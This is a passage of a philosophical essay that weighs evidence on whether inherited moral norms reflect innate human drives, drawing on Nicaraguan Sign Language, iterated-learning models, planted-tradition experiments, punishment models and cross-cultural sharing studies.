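Before the 1970s most deaf people in Nicaragua stayed at home and seldom met one another. Some developed "home signs" to use with their families, but these varied widely, and no common sign language emerged. An expanded special school opened in the capital, Managua, in 1977, and a vocational school opened in 1981. Together they had about 50 deaf pupils at first and more than 200 within a few years. The teachers used Spanish, with little success. The pupils gestured to one another, and each new intake learned from the children already there.

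Senghas, Kita and Özyürek (2004), in *Children creating core properties of language*, showed a cartoon to 30 deaf signers and 10 hearing Spanish speakers and filmed them retelling the story. Ten of the signers had joined the signing community before 1984, ten from 1984 to 1993, and ten after 1993. Adults tend to keep the language of their childhood, so the oldest cohort's signing gives some idea of how the language began.

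The researchers looked at descriptions of movements such as rolling down a hill. A single hand movement can show the rolling and the descent together, or two movements can show them separately. The hearing speakers never separated them in their gestures. The first cohort of signers did so in 27 per cent of these descriptions, the second in 78 per cent and the third in 73 per cent. All three cohorts also produced sequences such as "roll, descend, roll", in which the repeated sign shows that both things happened together. The hearing speakers never did this either, so the children can't simply have copied it from them.

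Researchers dispute how much grammar this amounts to. Getz (2015), in *The Developmental Trajectory of Combinatorial Patterning in Nicaraguan Sign Language*, argues that splitting a movement into parts is necessary for a combinatorial grammar but doesn't prove one exists, since the parts must also combine by rules. Mature sign languages often express several parts of a movement at once, so the sequences may be a passing stage. Brentari, Goldin-Meadow and colleagues (2024), in *The organization of verb meaning in Lengua de Señas Nicaragüense (LSN)*, compared home signers with the first two cohorts and found that the second cohort was the most likely to spread a description over several verbs. But they caution that one language's history can't establish a universal preference, because social circumstances also affect how languages change.

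The children also had hearing people's gestures to build on. Kocab, Senghas and Pyers (2022), in *From Seed to System*, filmed 34 signers and 16 hearing people who knew no sign language as they asked questions such as "who?" and "where?". The hearing people rarely furrowed their brows, but among the second and third cohorts of signers a furrowed brow regularly marked a question. Kocab and colleagues had expected signers to adopt the expressions that hearing people used most often, held longest or timed to coincide with the question word, but the furrow didn't rank first on any of these measures. Children's ways of learning may explain why the language acquired a regular question marker, but nobody could have predicted this one from the gestures around them.

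### Why song and grammar are weak evidence about morals

The finches and the signers both developed structure that was missing from the examples they copied, so a culture can become more orderly than what its founders started with. It is much less clear that moral norms would develop the same way.

A signer who uses the same sign as everyone else benefits at once, because the others understand, so there is little temptation to cheat and little need for punishment. But a rule about sharing meat requires a hungry person to give some of it up, and somebody has to object when they refuse. The starting problem is about rules like this, and neither the finches nor the signers had to solve it.

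The two cases are also better evidence about learning than about drives. The finches' songs changed because pupils copied some sounds more faithfully than others. Senghas and colleagues attribute the signers' sequences to children's tendency to break what they see into parts and put the parts in order. According to the regress objection, by contrast, norms come from what feels good or bad. People might also find some moral rules easier to learn than others, but we can't infer which ones from a finch's difficulty with long syllables.

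Feher and colleagues knew what normal finch song sounded like and could measure how close each generation came to it. We have no comparable record of the morals that human drives would produce by themselves. We can't get one from the children in Managua, because they came from families that already had norms. They arrived at school without a shared language, but a child can learn from a slap or a smile without knowing any Spanish.

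## Whether inherited norms drift back toward inborn preferences

Norms often begin by accident. Suppose a village headman falls ill after eating eel and forbids everyone to touch it, and the villagers still avoid eel a century later. No innate drive led them to avoid eel in particular. This seems to count against premise 3, which holds only if innate drives roughly determined which norms people ended up with.

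The premise has a good defence, however. Each generation learns its norms afresh and makes mistakes. If those mistakes lean towards what human minds favour, a norm that began by accident will gradually turn into one that suits people better, or disappear. The songs of the untaught finches changed in roughly this way. How a norm started would then hardly matter, because every starting point would lead to the same norms.

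### Where a chain of learners ends up

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, gave this idea a mathematical form. They studied iterated learning, in which each person learns from someone who learned in the same way. Their learners use Bayes' rule, a formula for combining new evidence with what one already thought likely. What a learner thinks likely before seeing any evidence is the learner's prior. Each learner goes through four steps:

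1. See some of the previous learner's behaviour.
2. Use Bayes' rule to work out how probable each possible language is, given that behaviour and the prior.
3. Choose a language at random, in proportion to those probabilities.
4. Speak it, which gives the next learner something to learn from.

Griffiths and Kalish proved that, in a chain of people who each learn from the one before, the chance of a learner choosing a given language moves towards that language's prior probability, whatever the first learner spoke. This happens because the prior affects every learner, while the first learner's choice enters the chain only once. The proof applies equally to norms.

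A large band of hunters might have two rival norms for dividing meat. Under "equal shares", everyone gets the same. Under "hunter's half", whoever made the kill keeps half. Children have a prior of 0.8 for equal shares and 0.2 for hunter's half. Each child watches one adult divide meat once, and what the child sees is misleading 10 per cent of the time, perhaps because the adult cuts badly or is unusually generous.

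A child who sees an unequal division weighs 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for equal shares against 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for hunter's half, so the probability of equal shares is 0.08 / 0.26, or about 31 per cent. After an equal division, the weights are 0.72 and 0.02, and the probability of equal shares is about 97 per cent.

If every adult starts out following hunter's half, nine in ten children see an unequal division and one in ten sees an equal one, so about 37 per cent of them (0.9 × 0.31 + 0.1 × 0.97) adopt equal shares. In the next generation, about 91 per cent of the children who watch an equal-shares adult adopt that norm, as do 37 per cent of those who watch a hunter's-half adult. The overall proportion therefore rises to 57 per cent, and to 68 per cent a generation later. It stops rising at 80 per cent, where as many children abandon equal shares after watching an equal-shares adult as adopt it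 after watching a hunter's-half adult.

Percentage of the band following equal shares:

| Generation | Nobody at first, 10% misleading | Everybody at first, 10% misleading | Nobody at first, 1% misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 37 | 91 | 5 |
| 2 | 57 | 86 | 9 |
| 3 | 68 | 83 | 14 |
| 10 | 80 | 80 | 37 |
| Eventually | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Better information slows the drift. When observation misleads children only 1 per cent of the time, the band takes about 11 generations to get halfway to 80 per cent. If observation never misled them, the founders' norm would last for ever.

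This result would support premise 3 and also help the regress objection in another way. A child who never saw anyone divide meat would have only the prior to go on, and so would choose equal shares 80 per cent of the time, the same rate as the settled band. If human culture worked this way and had had time to settle, people with elders would behave much as people without elders would, and the upbringing confound would disappear. In the earlier invented example, by contrast, the lone learner fell well short of the settled population, as isolated finches do.

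### What happens when the assumptions fail

The proof assumes that children choose norms in proportion to their probabilities. If they instead always adopted the more probable norm, children in the example would copy what they saw, because a prior of 0.8 can't outweigh an observation that is right nine times out of ten, and the band would settle at 50 per cent. If observations were wrong more than 20 per cent of the time, children would ignore them and all adopt equal shares. Griffiths and Kalish defend their assumption by noting that people in experiments often match their choices to the probabilities, though they add that few researchers have examined this for language.

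Each child in the proof also learns from one adult, while real children watch many. Suppose that each child sees five adults divide meat once each, and assumes that all five follow the same norm. Equal shares then rises to only about 10 per cent and stays there if everybody starts with hunter's half, but it rises to about 99 per cent if the band starts evenly split. A child who has seen four ordinary divisions no longer infers a different norm from one odd one, so a norm that most people already follow can persist indefinitely despite the prior. This change seems to me the most damaging, because children normally learn from several people, and the outcome then depends on the band's history.

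Some norms also spread for reasons unrelated to how easily people learn them. If adults who follow hunter's half attract twice as many pupils, perhaps because they are richer, the original band settles at about 61 per cent. Punishment, covered in the next section, can give a norm a similar advantage.

Finally, the proof assumes that all learners have the same prior. In *When extremists win*, Navarro, Perfors and colleagues (2018) simulated chains of learners with different priors, who had to decide how often a grammatical rule applies. Half expected it to apply 67 per cent of the time but changed their minds easily, and half expected 9 per cent and were stubborn. The average expectation was 38 per cent, but the chain settled at 27 per cent. In another simulation, the 5 per cent of learners who strongly favoured the rule pulled the chain to almost 80 per cent, although the other 95 per cent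 had no leaning either way.

Stubborn learners have this influence because everyone else responds to them even though they hardly respond to others. Navarro and colleagues found the same pattern with real people. They asked 320 Americans and Australians to predict who would be Australian prime minister after the 2016 election, and gave each of them a tip from a well-informed but tipsy friend. Most Americans followed the tip, whereas Australians tended to name Malcolm Turnbull whatever the tip was. The researchers then formed chains, using one person's answer as the next person's tip, and the people with firm views dominated the mixed chains.

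So if drives vary in strength, norms may suit the people who feel most strongly about a matter. A rule about cleanliness, for example, could come mostly from unusually squeamish people. It would still be a product of innate drives, as premise 3 requires, but not of the drives a typical child has.

### Planted traditions in the laboratory

Psychologists began testing whether arbitrary traditions decay long before anyone had modeled the process mathematically. They used an illusion in which a small, stationary light in a completely dark room appears to move. People asked how far it moved rely heavily on what others say. Jacobs and Campbell published the pioneering experiment in 1961, and MacNeil and Sherif (1976) describe it in *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*. People left to themselves said the light moved about 4 inches. Jacobs and Campbell planted confederates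 who posed as ordinary participants and said 15 or 16 inches. They then replaced the members of each group one at a time, first the confederates and then the people who had learned from them.

Newcomers gave somewhat lower estimates than the people they learned from, so the tradition shrank with each replacement. It lasted several rounds after the last confederate left but fell sharply towards the ordinary estimate. Jacobs and Campbell had expected that a strong enough start might make the tradition permanent. It faded even when three of the four original group members were confederates, and the number of confederates made little clear difference.

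MacNeil and Sherif suspected that the planted norm had been too strange. People who judge the light for themselves give answers spread over about 7 inches, but the earlier confederates' answers never varied by more than one inch. So MacNeil and Sherif gave their own confederates a 7-inch range, centred on 12 inches in some groups and 18 in others, and ran further groups without confederates for comparison. The participants were teenage boys in groups of four, and each boy made 30 judgements per generation. The confederates left during the first three generations, and the groups continued for eight more.

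Median judgement in inches, once only genuine participants remained:

| Generation | No planted norm | Planted at 12 inches | Planted at 18 inches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 11.2 | 16.5 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 10.5 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 9.5 | 7.7 |
| 8 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 6.0 |

Both traditions moved towards the unplanted norm, and by the eighth generation the differences between the three conditions were no longer statistically significant. With only two groups per condition, that isn't strong evidence that the differences had disappeared.

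The 18-inch tradition started further from the natural estimate than the 12-inch one but ended up closer to it. If each generation had kept the same proportion of that distance, as in the finch researchers' equation, the 18-inch groups would have stayed above the 12-inch ones. The 12-inch groups kept about 89 per cent of the distance per generation and the 18-inch groups about 74 per cent, if the natural estimate is taken as 4.5 inches. People seem to discount a tradition more heavily when it is far from their own impression, which would let mildly odd norms last much longer than very odd ones.

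A tradition that is no odder than the alternatives may not decay at all. MacNeil and Sherif also describe an experiment by Weick and Gilfillan (1971), in which groups of three played a game without talking. Each player offered a number, and the three numbers had to add up to a target. Groups could use at least 25 procedures to do this, some much harder than others. Groups that started with a hard procedure had switched to an easier one by the fourth generation. Groups that started with an easy one kept it for all 11 generations, although other procedures were just as easy.

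Much of culture probably works this way. Human minds rule out some norms and leave a large set that suits them about equally well, and a society ends up with particular norms from that set by accident. Premise 3 then holds for the limits on the set but not for which norms a society takes from it.

Generalizing from these games to morality is a big step, because the participants had no reason to care about the light or the numbers. MacNeil and Sherif point out that people cling to religious and political attitudes for generations, even when those attitudes no longer suit their circumstances. English spelling has also stayed awkward since Norman scribes wrote English by French rules.

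### Cultural attraction

The anthropologist Dan Sperber uses a similar drift, called cultural attraction, to explain why stories and beliefs stay stable. People seldom copy a story exactly. They forget parts, fill gaps and improve what seems weak, and many of them change it in the same direction because human minds are alike. In Sperber's example, some versions of "Little Red Riding Hood" are easier to remember and more satisfying than others, so different storytellers tend to end up with these versions, which are called attractors. Sperber attributes their appeal partly to universal psychology and partly to local culture, and only the universal part supports premise 3.

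In *When does psychology drive culture?*, Morin (2011) argues that shared psychology influences a tradition most when the tradition passes through many people, each of whom reaches only a few others. Children's games are a good example. A group of children aged six to twelve turns over completely every six years, so a game that has lasted sixty years has survived about ten turnovers, which few dull games could do. Games in which a touch passes on an imaginary disease have appeared in many countries, apparently independently. American children call the disease "cooties", British children once called it "lurgi", and children in Madagascar called it leprosy.

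Traditions backed by powerful institutions don't need the same appeal. Morin contrasts the ancestor spirits of the Kwaio, who live in small, scattered settlements in the Solomon Islands, with the Christianity that missionaries brought. The Kwaio had to pass on their beliefs from person to person, and the beliefs that survived were mostly about what the spirits want and how they might intervene. Missionaries could teach that God is both three and one because they had trained teachers and written texts, and could address hundreds of people at once. Most people on the Kwaio's island are now Christian. Norms passed down through schools, courts and scriptures may therefore be worse evidence of human drives than playground games.

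### Table manners since Erasmus

Most of this evidence concerns what people find easy to learn or believe. Nichols (2002), in *On the Genealogy of Norms*, tested whether an inborn emotion, disgust, also helps norms survive. Psychologists have found disgust at bodily fluids and similar things in many cultures. Nichols expected rules against disgusting acts to last longer because people remember upsetting things better in the long run. In one experiment, people who learned a list of words recalled the emotional ones worse than neutral ones after two minutes, but better after a week. People also take disgusting breaches of manners more seriously than other breaches. For example, they tend to think a guest shouldn't spit in a glass before drinking from it, even if the host says it's fine.

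The test used *On Good Manners for Boys*, a guide that Erasmus published in 1530 and that went through 130 editions. Nichols took 61 items from it. One person, who didn't know the hypothesis, judged which acts were likely to cause disgust, and two others judged which items still belonged to good manners. These two agreed on 88 per cent of the items. Nichols set aside four items in which Erasmus permitted something disgusting, such as catching spittle in a cloth. Of the remaining rules:

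| | Still good manners | No longer good manners |
|---|---|---|
| Rules against disgusting acts | 12 of 13 | 1 of 13 |
| Other rules | 12 of 44 | 32 of 44 |

The difference is large. It fits premise 3 better than the experiments with lights do, because disgust is plausibly an innate drive in the relevant sense. The rule that the cup and knife go on the right has also survived, though disgust doesn't support it. This is consistent with Nichols's claim, which is only that emotion improves a rule's chances of survival.

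The evidence comes from one book in one tradition, and it leaves unclear whether disgust shaped manners or manners shaped disgust. The sociologist Norbert Elias, whose history of manners led Nichols to Erasmus, argued that social pressure made Europeans more easily disgusted. In the Middle Ages, the advice was to spit beside the washbasin rather than in it; by the nineteenth century, spitting at any time was described as disgusting in an English manual. If manners shaped disgust, a modern judge will find breaches of the surviving rules disgusting partly because those rules survived. Nichols answers that people everywhere are predisposed to find body products repellent, even if culture can make them more sensitive. That seems reasonable for vomit but less certain for habits like blowing one's nose with two fingers.

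Disgust might also change norms through conflict rather than memory. *Asymmetries in punishment propensity may drive the civilizing process* (Strimling, Eriksson and de Barra, 2018) proposes that hygiene norms become stricter because people who prefer strict norms are more willing to punish those who prefer looser ones than the other way round. A strict minority could then change what most people do, as the stubborn learners did in the simulations. Drives would still explain the direction of change, but again they would be those of the people who are bothered most.

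Nichols thinks that norms against hurting people may have had the same advantage as norms against spitting, since other people's suffering upsets us from infancy. This is the most important case for the regress objection, and the one with the least evidence. Nichols has no list of ancient moral rules to compare with today's, and acknowledges that societies differ a great deal in the harm they allow. According to the philosopher Richard Brandt, for instance, the Hopi let children tie up birds and starve them to death, although they believed that the birds felt pain. If distress at suffering pulls norms towards kindness, other influences can overcome that pull, at least for a long time.

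### Why a prior is not a reward

Even if norms drifted all the way back to the prior, that would not establish premise 3, because a prior is not an innate drive. A prior affects what a person concludes from evidence. Griffiths and Kalish suggest thinking of it as how much evidence someone needs before adopting a given language. An innate drive makes something feel good or bad. We might call both preferences, but people can easily dislike a rule that is easy to learn, or like one that is hard to learn. "The eldest child gets everything" is very easy to learn, though most younger children would hate it. A fair way to share the costs of a flood defence might please everyone and still take hours to explain. Iterated learning favours the rule about the eldest child unless something else, such as resentment, counteracts that effect.

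An innate drive can affect learning, as when disgust makes a rule easier to remember. But Griffiths and Kalish warn against treating a prior as a set of innate constraints specific to language. A prior includes everything that makes one conclusion easier to reach than another, such as limited memory, general habits of learning and what the learner knows about other subjects. *Model 16*, a tutorial on simulating iterated learning, lists "culturally acquired" expectations as one kind of prior. If a chain of learners settles at a prior of that kind, one piece of culture has only replaced another.

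Experiments on norms have difficulty separating inborn tendencies from upbringing, because their participants have already grown up with norms. In *Norms emerge through iterated learning* (2025), participants read about an island where purple berries are poisonous to yellow creatures called Glerks, or about a similar danger. They passed the information along chains of four generations, and norms emerged that were not in the original text. Human minds may naturally turn warnings into rules. The participants may also have learned to do so as children, since they all grew up hearing "that's dangerous" and "you mustn't" from the same adults, often together.

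## How norms that no drive favours can persist

Villagers can keep the headman's ban on eel in place by punishing anyone who breaks it, even though eel is good food that they would enjoy and, after a century, nobody remembers what was wrong with it. If people only learned the ban from one another, their liking for eel might slowly wear the ban away. Punishment is a problem for premise 3 because the threat of it can make people keep a rule that goes against every drive they have except the wish to avoid being punished.

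### Punishing people who don't punish

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who apply the mathematics of evolution to culture, modelled what punishment can sustain in their 1992 paper "Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups". *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (Krasnow, Delton and colleagues, 2015) explains the paper's two models. In the first, punishers get contributions from free riders, people who enjoy what a group produces without helping to produce it. Punishment can survive there if punishers gain more from the extra contributions than they lose by punishing. It doesn't take over, because once punishers are common, people do better by contributing and leaving the punishing to others. In the second model, which is the source of the title's "anything else", people punish both free riders and anyone who fails to punish.

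Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, give a version with payoffs simple enough to work through by hand. Obeying a rule pays better than breaking it when

N × p × (1 − e) × ρ > C

C is what a person loses by obeying. N is the number of people in the group, p is the share of them who punish, and e is the chance that someone who means to punish fails to do so. ρ (rho) is what an offender loses from each punishment.

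Suppose ten villagers can punish anyone who breaks a ban on eating eel. A villager loses 6 points by going without eel, each punishment takes 2 points from the offender and 1 from the punisher, and people fail to do what they intend 5 per cent of the time. If all ten punish, someone who eats eel gains 6 points and can expect to lose 10 × 0.95 × 2 = 19. The ban still holds with four punishers, when the expected loss is 7.6, but with three the loss falls to 5.7 and people start eating eel.

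The formula has no term for the good that the rule does. Henrich and Boyd's rule is useful because it has everyone contribute to something the whole group shares. But those who break the rule get the same share as those who keep it, so the benefit cancels out when a person compares keeping the rule with breaking it. A pointless ban is therefore exactly as stable as a duty to mend the flood bank, if each takes 6 points from every villager. Every villager might be better off without the ban, but none could gain by being the first to ignore it.

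The punishers still need a reason to punish. With ten villagers who each slip up one time in twenty, an offence happens about every other round, so a punisher loses about half a point per round. Villagers who obey the ban but never punish avoid this small loss. If others copy them because they are slightly better off, the number of punishers eventually falls below four and the ban collapses. Boyd and Richerson's second model prevents this by treating failure to punish as another offence, so a villager who ignores an eel-eater avoids losing 1 point but risks losing 19.

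Somebody must then punish those who fail to punish the non-punishers, and so on without end. Henrich and Boyd accept the logic but think it resembles "a mathematical trick", since real people surely don't track offences five levels up.

### Copying the majority

Their own solution needs only a few levels. They assume that people tend to copy whoever is doing best, and also have a slight tendency to copy the majority, called conformist copying. They then calculate how much weight people must give to the majority, on a scale from 0 to 1, for a common practice to survive even though it puts those who follow it at a disadvantage.

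If nobody punishes, the weight has to be more than 0.5. Henrich and Boyd rule that out, because in such a society no new practice could ever spread, however useful. With punishment, the village needs far less:

| Highest level of punishment in the village | Weight on the majority needed to sustain it |
|---|---|
| Villagers punish eel-eaters | 0.025 |
| They also punish those who let eel-eaters off | 0.013 |
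| They also punish those who let *them* off | 0.006 |

The required weight roughly halves at each level because one more person has to slip up before anyone needs to punish at that level. A practice that people rarely have to carry out burdens them very little, so a faint inclination to do as others do is enough to sustain it. Once the highest level is secure, it makes punishing worthwhile at the level below, and so on down to the ban itself. With enough levels, any inclination to follow the majority, however weak, is enough to sustain the ban.

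This result holds only if the chance of a slip is less than one divided by the size of the group, which is harder to achieve in large societies. Otherwise, the burden of policing doesn't shrink at higher levels. Ten villagers meet this condition if each goes wrong less than a tenth of the time. In a town of a thousand where everyone polices everyone, each person would have to go wrong less than one time in a thousand.

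People have good reasons to copy the majority. Henrich and McElreath, in *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution*, imagine hunters judging whether blowguns bring in more game than bows. Each hunter alone has a 60 per cent chance of noticing that blowguns are slightly better. A newcomer who looks at ten hunters and does what most of them do has about a 75 per cent chance of choosing the blowgun. This works because the ten hunters formed their opinions separately. If ten villagers all took the eel ban from one headman, their agreement is no better evidence than his opinion alone, but a child who copies the majority can't tell whether the villagers formed their opinions separately.

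People also can't safely drop every custom that seems pointless. Henrich (2023), in *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human*, describes traditional recipes in the Americas that add wood ash to maize. The ash releases niacin, a vitamin the body can't otherwise get from maize, and so prevents the disease pellagra. Cooks told researchers that adding ash was just their custom and wasn't necessary. A cook who left it out for that reason would have harmed her family. The trust in custom that preserves this practice would also preserve the eel ban, and Henrich agrees that useful habits of learning can preserve harmful practices.

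### Whether people punish like this

These models show what could happen if people punished as the models assume, but Krasnow and colleagues doubt that real people punish non-punishers. *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions*, a study of the anger people feel at wrongdoers, reports a wider criticism, that researchers rarely see bystanders in small societies punish anyone at a real loss to themselves. Field research suggests that people wait until others are willing to join in, so that each loses little by punishing. This weakens the case for long chains of punishment. But someone who eats eel is no better off if the neighbours wait for one another and then punish together, and the neighbours have less reason to stop.

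A more serious doubt is whether people will punish breaches of any rule at all. The models assume that people would punish generosity as readily as theft if the rule forbade it. However, *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* found that participants punished partners for defecting, apparently because they felt let down, but not for departing from what most people did. Some players in such games do punish others for cooperating, but only in a small proportion of cases. As in the other experiments on norms, the preference for punishing defection could come from upbringing.

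Krasnow and colleagues offer a rival account in which punishing benefits the punisher. In their simulations, anyone punished for free riding cooperates from then on whenever their punisher is present. Agents can also evolve to punish only some of the time, and they move between groups of 5 to 25 members, so they keep meeting new free riders. Over 10,000 generations, both punishment and cooperation evolved easily without conformist copying or competition between groups. This is close to Byrnes's suggestion that the first punishers were defending their own interests. If their account is right, rules that benefit the people who enforce them should be much more common than eel bans, since nobody benefits from stopping a neighbour eating eel. But because the simulations didn't allow agents to punish cooperators, they can show how a useful norm might start but not that a useless one would die out.

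### Competition between groups

If punishment can hold almost any norm in place, something else has to explain which norms we find. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *Rapid cultural adaptation can facilitate the evolution of large-scale cooperation*, say that the norms that can be stable range from ruthlessly spiteful to helpful, and they think that competition between groups favours the helpful ones. A village that shares its food and mends its flood bank will tend to outlast one where neighbours ruin each other's crops, even if both ways of life are stable once established. This process, cultural group selection, needn't involve killing anyone. *Model 11*, a tutorial on simulating it, points out that members of a defeated group can join the winners, and that people may migrate to a society with better welfare. Henrich and Boyd add that people can also copy their more prosperous neighbours.

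These routes have different implications for premise 3. People who move to the next valley because life is better there are acting on what feels good and bad to them, so their drives help determine which norms spread. Conquest spreads whatever norms help groups win wars, and those could include harsh discipline that hardly anyone enjoys living under.

Researchers disagree about how strong the process is. It works only if groups stay different, and people who marry into a group or learn from outsiders constantly reduce the differences. The biologists Laurent Lehmann, Marcus Feldman and colleagues published models in which culture could make it harder for cooperation to evolve. Boyd and colleagues replied that these models understate the strength of learning relative to migration. They simulated 500 groups of 100 people, half of the groups with one norm and half with another. People looked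 outside their own group for someone to copy 2 per cent of the time. Boyd and colleagues measured how distinct the groups stayed on a scale from 0, where all groups have the same mixture of norms, to 1, where each group has a single norm. When people were only slightly inclined to copy whoever was doing better, the figure fell to about 0.2. When the inclination was strong, it stayed at about 0.8, because newcomers soon found that they did best by following the local norm and adopted it.

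Boyd and colleagues conclude that the dispute is about facts rather than logic, and they cite cases in which a new practice spread through a whole society in less than a generation. Such rapid spread seems plausible for practices with visible benefits, such as a better crop. It's less clear that a newcomer can see which moral rules make a village prosper. Other anthropologists object that enthusiasm for group selection has led researchers to neglect what happens inside groups, where people push for the rules that suit them.

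The punishment model is the more damaging part of the theory for premise 3. If group competition is weak, societies can indefinitely keep whatever norms their history produced. If it is strong, norms converge on those that make groups succeed. The drives determine the outcome only where the norms they favour happen to be the ones that make groups succeed.

### How much people share in different societies

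In the earlier invented example, every society with the same drives ended up with the same concern for others, wherever it started. But Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003) note in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation* that real societies with the same environment and technology often have quite different institutions. They regard this as a problem for any theory that derives institutions directly from human nature.

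Joseph Henrich and a team of anthropologists and economists measured such differences with games played for real money or goods. In the dictator game, a player divides a sum with an anonymous stranger as they like. Silk and House, in *How to become good*, report that people in Western societies typically give away 20 to 30 per cent, and that the amounts varied widely across fifteen small-scale societies. Henrich's team also used the ultimatum game, in which the stranger can refuse the offer and leave both players with nothing. In results published in 2001, average offers ranged from 26 per cent among the Machiguenga, who farm and forage in the Peruvian Amazon, to 58 per cent in Lamalera, an Indonesian village whose men hunt whales in large crews.

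According to Silk and House, people gave more in larger societies that were more involved in markets, where they often have to cooperate with strangers, and less in smaller ones where they mostly deal with relatives and friends. This pattern counts against the idea that sharing norms are pure historical accident, but it isn't evidence for innate drives, since the Machiguenga and the whalers presumably have the same ones. A defender of premise 3 could say that the same drives lead to different norms in different circumstances, much as thirst leads people to dig wells in one place and collect rain in another. But markets are a product of culture, so on this account people's norms depend on their drives together with institutions that earlier people happened to build.

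Joan Silk, Bailey House and their collaborators wanted to know when children begin to differ in this way. They let children choose either one treat for themselves and one for another child, or two treats for themselves and none for the other child. Children from different societies chose similarly until about age seven to nine, when they began to behave like the adults around them.

House and other collaborators published a larger study of eight societies in 2020. Adults first watched a video in which a local person said that the generous and selfish options were both fine, then chose between them. Next they watched one video in which the generous option was called "right and good" and another in which the selfish option was, and picked the video they thought more correct. How likely adults were to be generous depended partly on how many people in their society favoured the generous video,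 even after accounting for which video they favoured themselves. Each of more than 800 children aged 4 to 17 watched just one of the three videos. The youngest understood the videos but mostly ignored them. By about six to eight, children were more likely to share if they had seen the generous video and to keep both treats if they had seen the selfish one. This change happened at about the same age in all eight societies.

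Children's willingness to follow a local norm seems to develop in much the same way in all eight societies, although the norms themselves differ. We would expect this if children were innately disposed to adopt norms but much of the content was left open. The youngest children's similar choices are perhaps the closest evidence in this research of what drives produce without norms. But a four-year-old has had four years of upbringing, and the game only involves a snack. A child who follows a stranger's video once may also go back to their previous way of sharing the next day.

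### The end of slavery

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest that people's drives also fail to settle much larger matters than sharing treats. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that slavery mostly ended because of Christian universalism, the belief that one God made all human beings and that all are therefore equal before him. This belief may have spread because those who held it cared about the souls of distant strangers and sent out missionaries. Yudkowsky and Soares would like to think that humanity would have turned against slavery on any path, but they see little sign of it. They also doubt that anyone has properly tested whether a society can stay universalist for a century or two without a religion that supports it.

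Historians would accept part of their reading. Nine of the twelve founders of the London committee that began the campaign against the British slave trade in 1787 were Quakers, and evangelical Christians led the campaign in Parliament. But Christians had by then lived with slavery for about seventeen centuries, and American slaveholders used the Bible to defend it, so the doctrine can hardly have been sufficient. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown argues in *Moral Capital* that many Britons disapproved of slavery long before they acted against it, and that the American Revolution turned this disapproval into a movement by calling the British Empire's moral standing into question. Enslaved people themselves had little need of a doctrine to object to their enslavement. In the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, they rose in 1791 and forced the authorities to declare them free two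 years later.

Brown's account makes abolition seem more accidental than Yudkowsky and Soares do, because it depends on a war as well as on religion. The Haitian revolt suggests abolition was less accidental, since people anywhere would hate to be enslaved. But that drive leads people to protect only themselves and perhaps their family and friends. It doesn't explain the norm against enslaving strangers, which many societies lacked for most of history. History ran only once, so we can't tell whether some other belief would eventually have produced that norm.

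Slavery lasted for thousands of years although enslaved people hated it, which makes it a more important example than the eel ban of what punishment can sustain. But unlike the eel ban, slavery suited some people's drives very well, and those people did most of the punishing.

### Who minds being punished

A defender of the regress objection can reply that punishment works only on beings who mind it. In the formula, ρ is the offender's loss from a punishment. If a villager felt no pain, needed nothing from the neighbours and didn't care what they thought, ρ would be zero, and no number of punishers could make the ban worth obeying. Henrich and Boyd's villagers learn by copying people who are better off, but that also presupposes a standard for being better off. The review *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* similarly treats following an enforced norm as plain self-interest. On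 this view, the rules come from history, but people obey them because of their innate drives.

I find this convincing as an explanation of why people follow norms. It implies that culture needs drives to work on, as in the second formula of the earlier example. But it doesn't save premise 3, because drives that can enforce any rule don't explain why people have a particular one. Fear of a beating supports the ban on eel, but it would support a duty to eat eel every Friday just as well.

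### How much the drives rule out

A better defence is that people argue about the rules they inherit, bend them, and drop those that don't seem to benefit anyone. Some anthropologists call this subjective selection, because practices survive by seeming useful to the people who keep them, whether or not they are. A village might keep a useless rain dance for centuries because rain always comes eventually, but it would be quicker to drop a rule that obviously made everyone hungry.

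The punishment model assumes that each villager decides alone. No one can gain by being the first to eat eel, but the whole village could meet and agree to end the ban. Drives would then help determine which norms survive, because people could jointly drop the ones they dislike. This works well only when people know that others share their dislike and can safely say so. If speaking against the ban counts as breaking it, the villagers may keep obeying a rule they all privately want to end.

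Powerful people's drives also have more influence on the filter. Elders can defend a rule that gives them the best meat, and slaveholders can defend slavery, as long as they have the power. In a sense, these norms come from innate drives, such as a liking for meat or comfort. But a child born today can't tell from its own drives which group had more power.

Surveys of moral rules give some idea of how much the filter determines. In a 2019 study, Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse searched ethnographies (anthropologists' descriptions of particular peoples) from 60 societies for moral judgements on seven kinds of conduct: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting other people's property. Of the 962 judgements they found, 961 were favourable. The exception came from the Pacific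 islands of Chuuk, where people could admire open theft as a show of dominance. Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry later used software to search ethnographies of 256 societies for words about the same seven kinds of conduct, and found most of the seven in most societies, in every region of the world.

That is strong evidence against "anything else". If punishment alone decided which norms persist, some societies should regard bravery as a vice or helping one's mother as shameful, and ethnographers would have recorded this. There is a weaker regularity in conduct too. Murder is far more common in some countries than in others, but everywhere the killers are usually young men.

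The seven headings are very broad, though. Curry and his colleagues chose them in advance from a theory that morality consists of ways to cooperate, so they weren't looking for rules about food, sex or the dead, where societies may differ more. They also recorded whether people approved of each kind of conduct, but not which kind they put first when two conflict. A judge who gives a cousin a job is helping a relative. Most readers will think the judge should put fairness first, but some people elsewhere would disagree. The headings also don't specify who belongs to the group that one ought to help. A slaveholder could be brave, generous to relatives, loyal to neighbours and strict about property, while counting slaves as property.

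Even the agreement that the surveys did find may not come from drives. Competition between groups would produce the same pattern, because a society that despised bravery and never returned favours would probably not have survived to be studied.

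## Whether earlier people had the same drives, and how children take up culture

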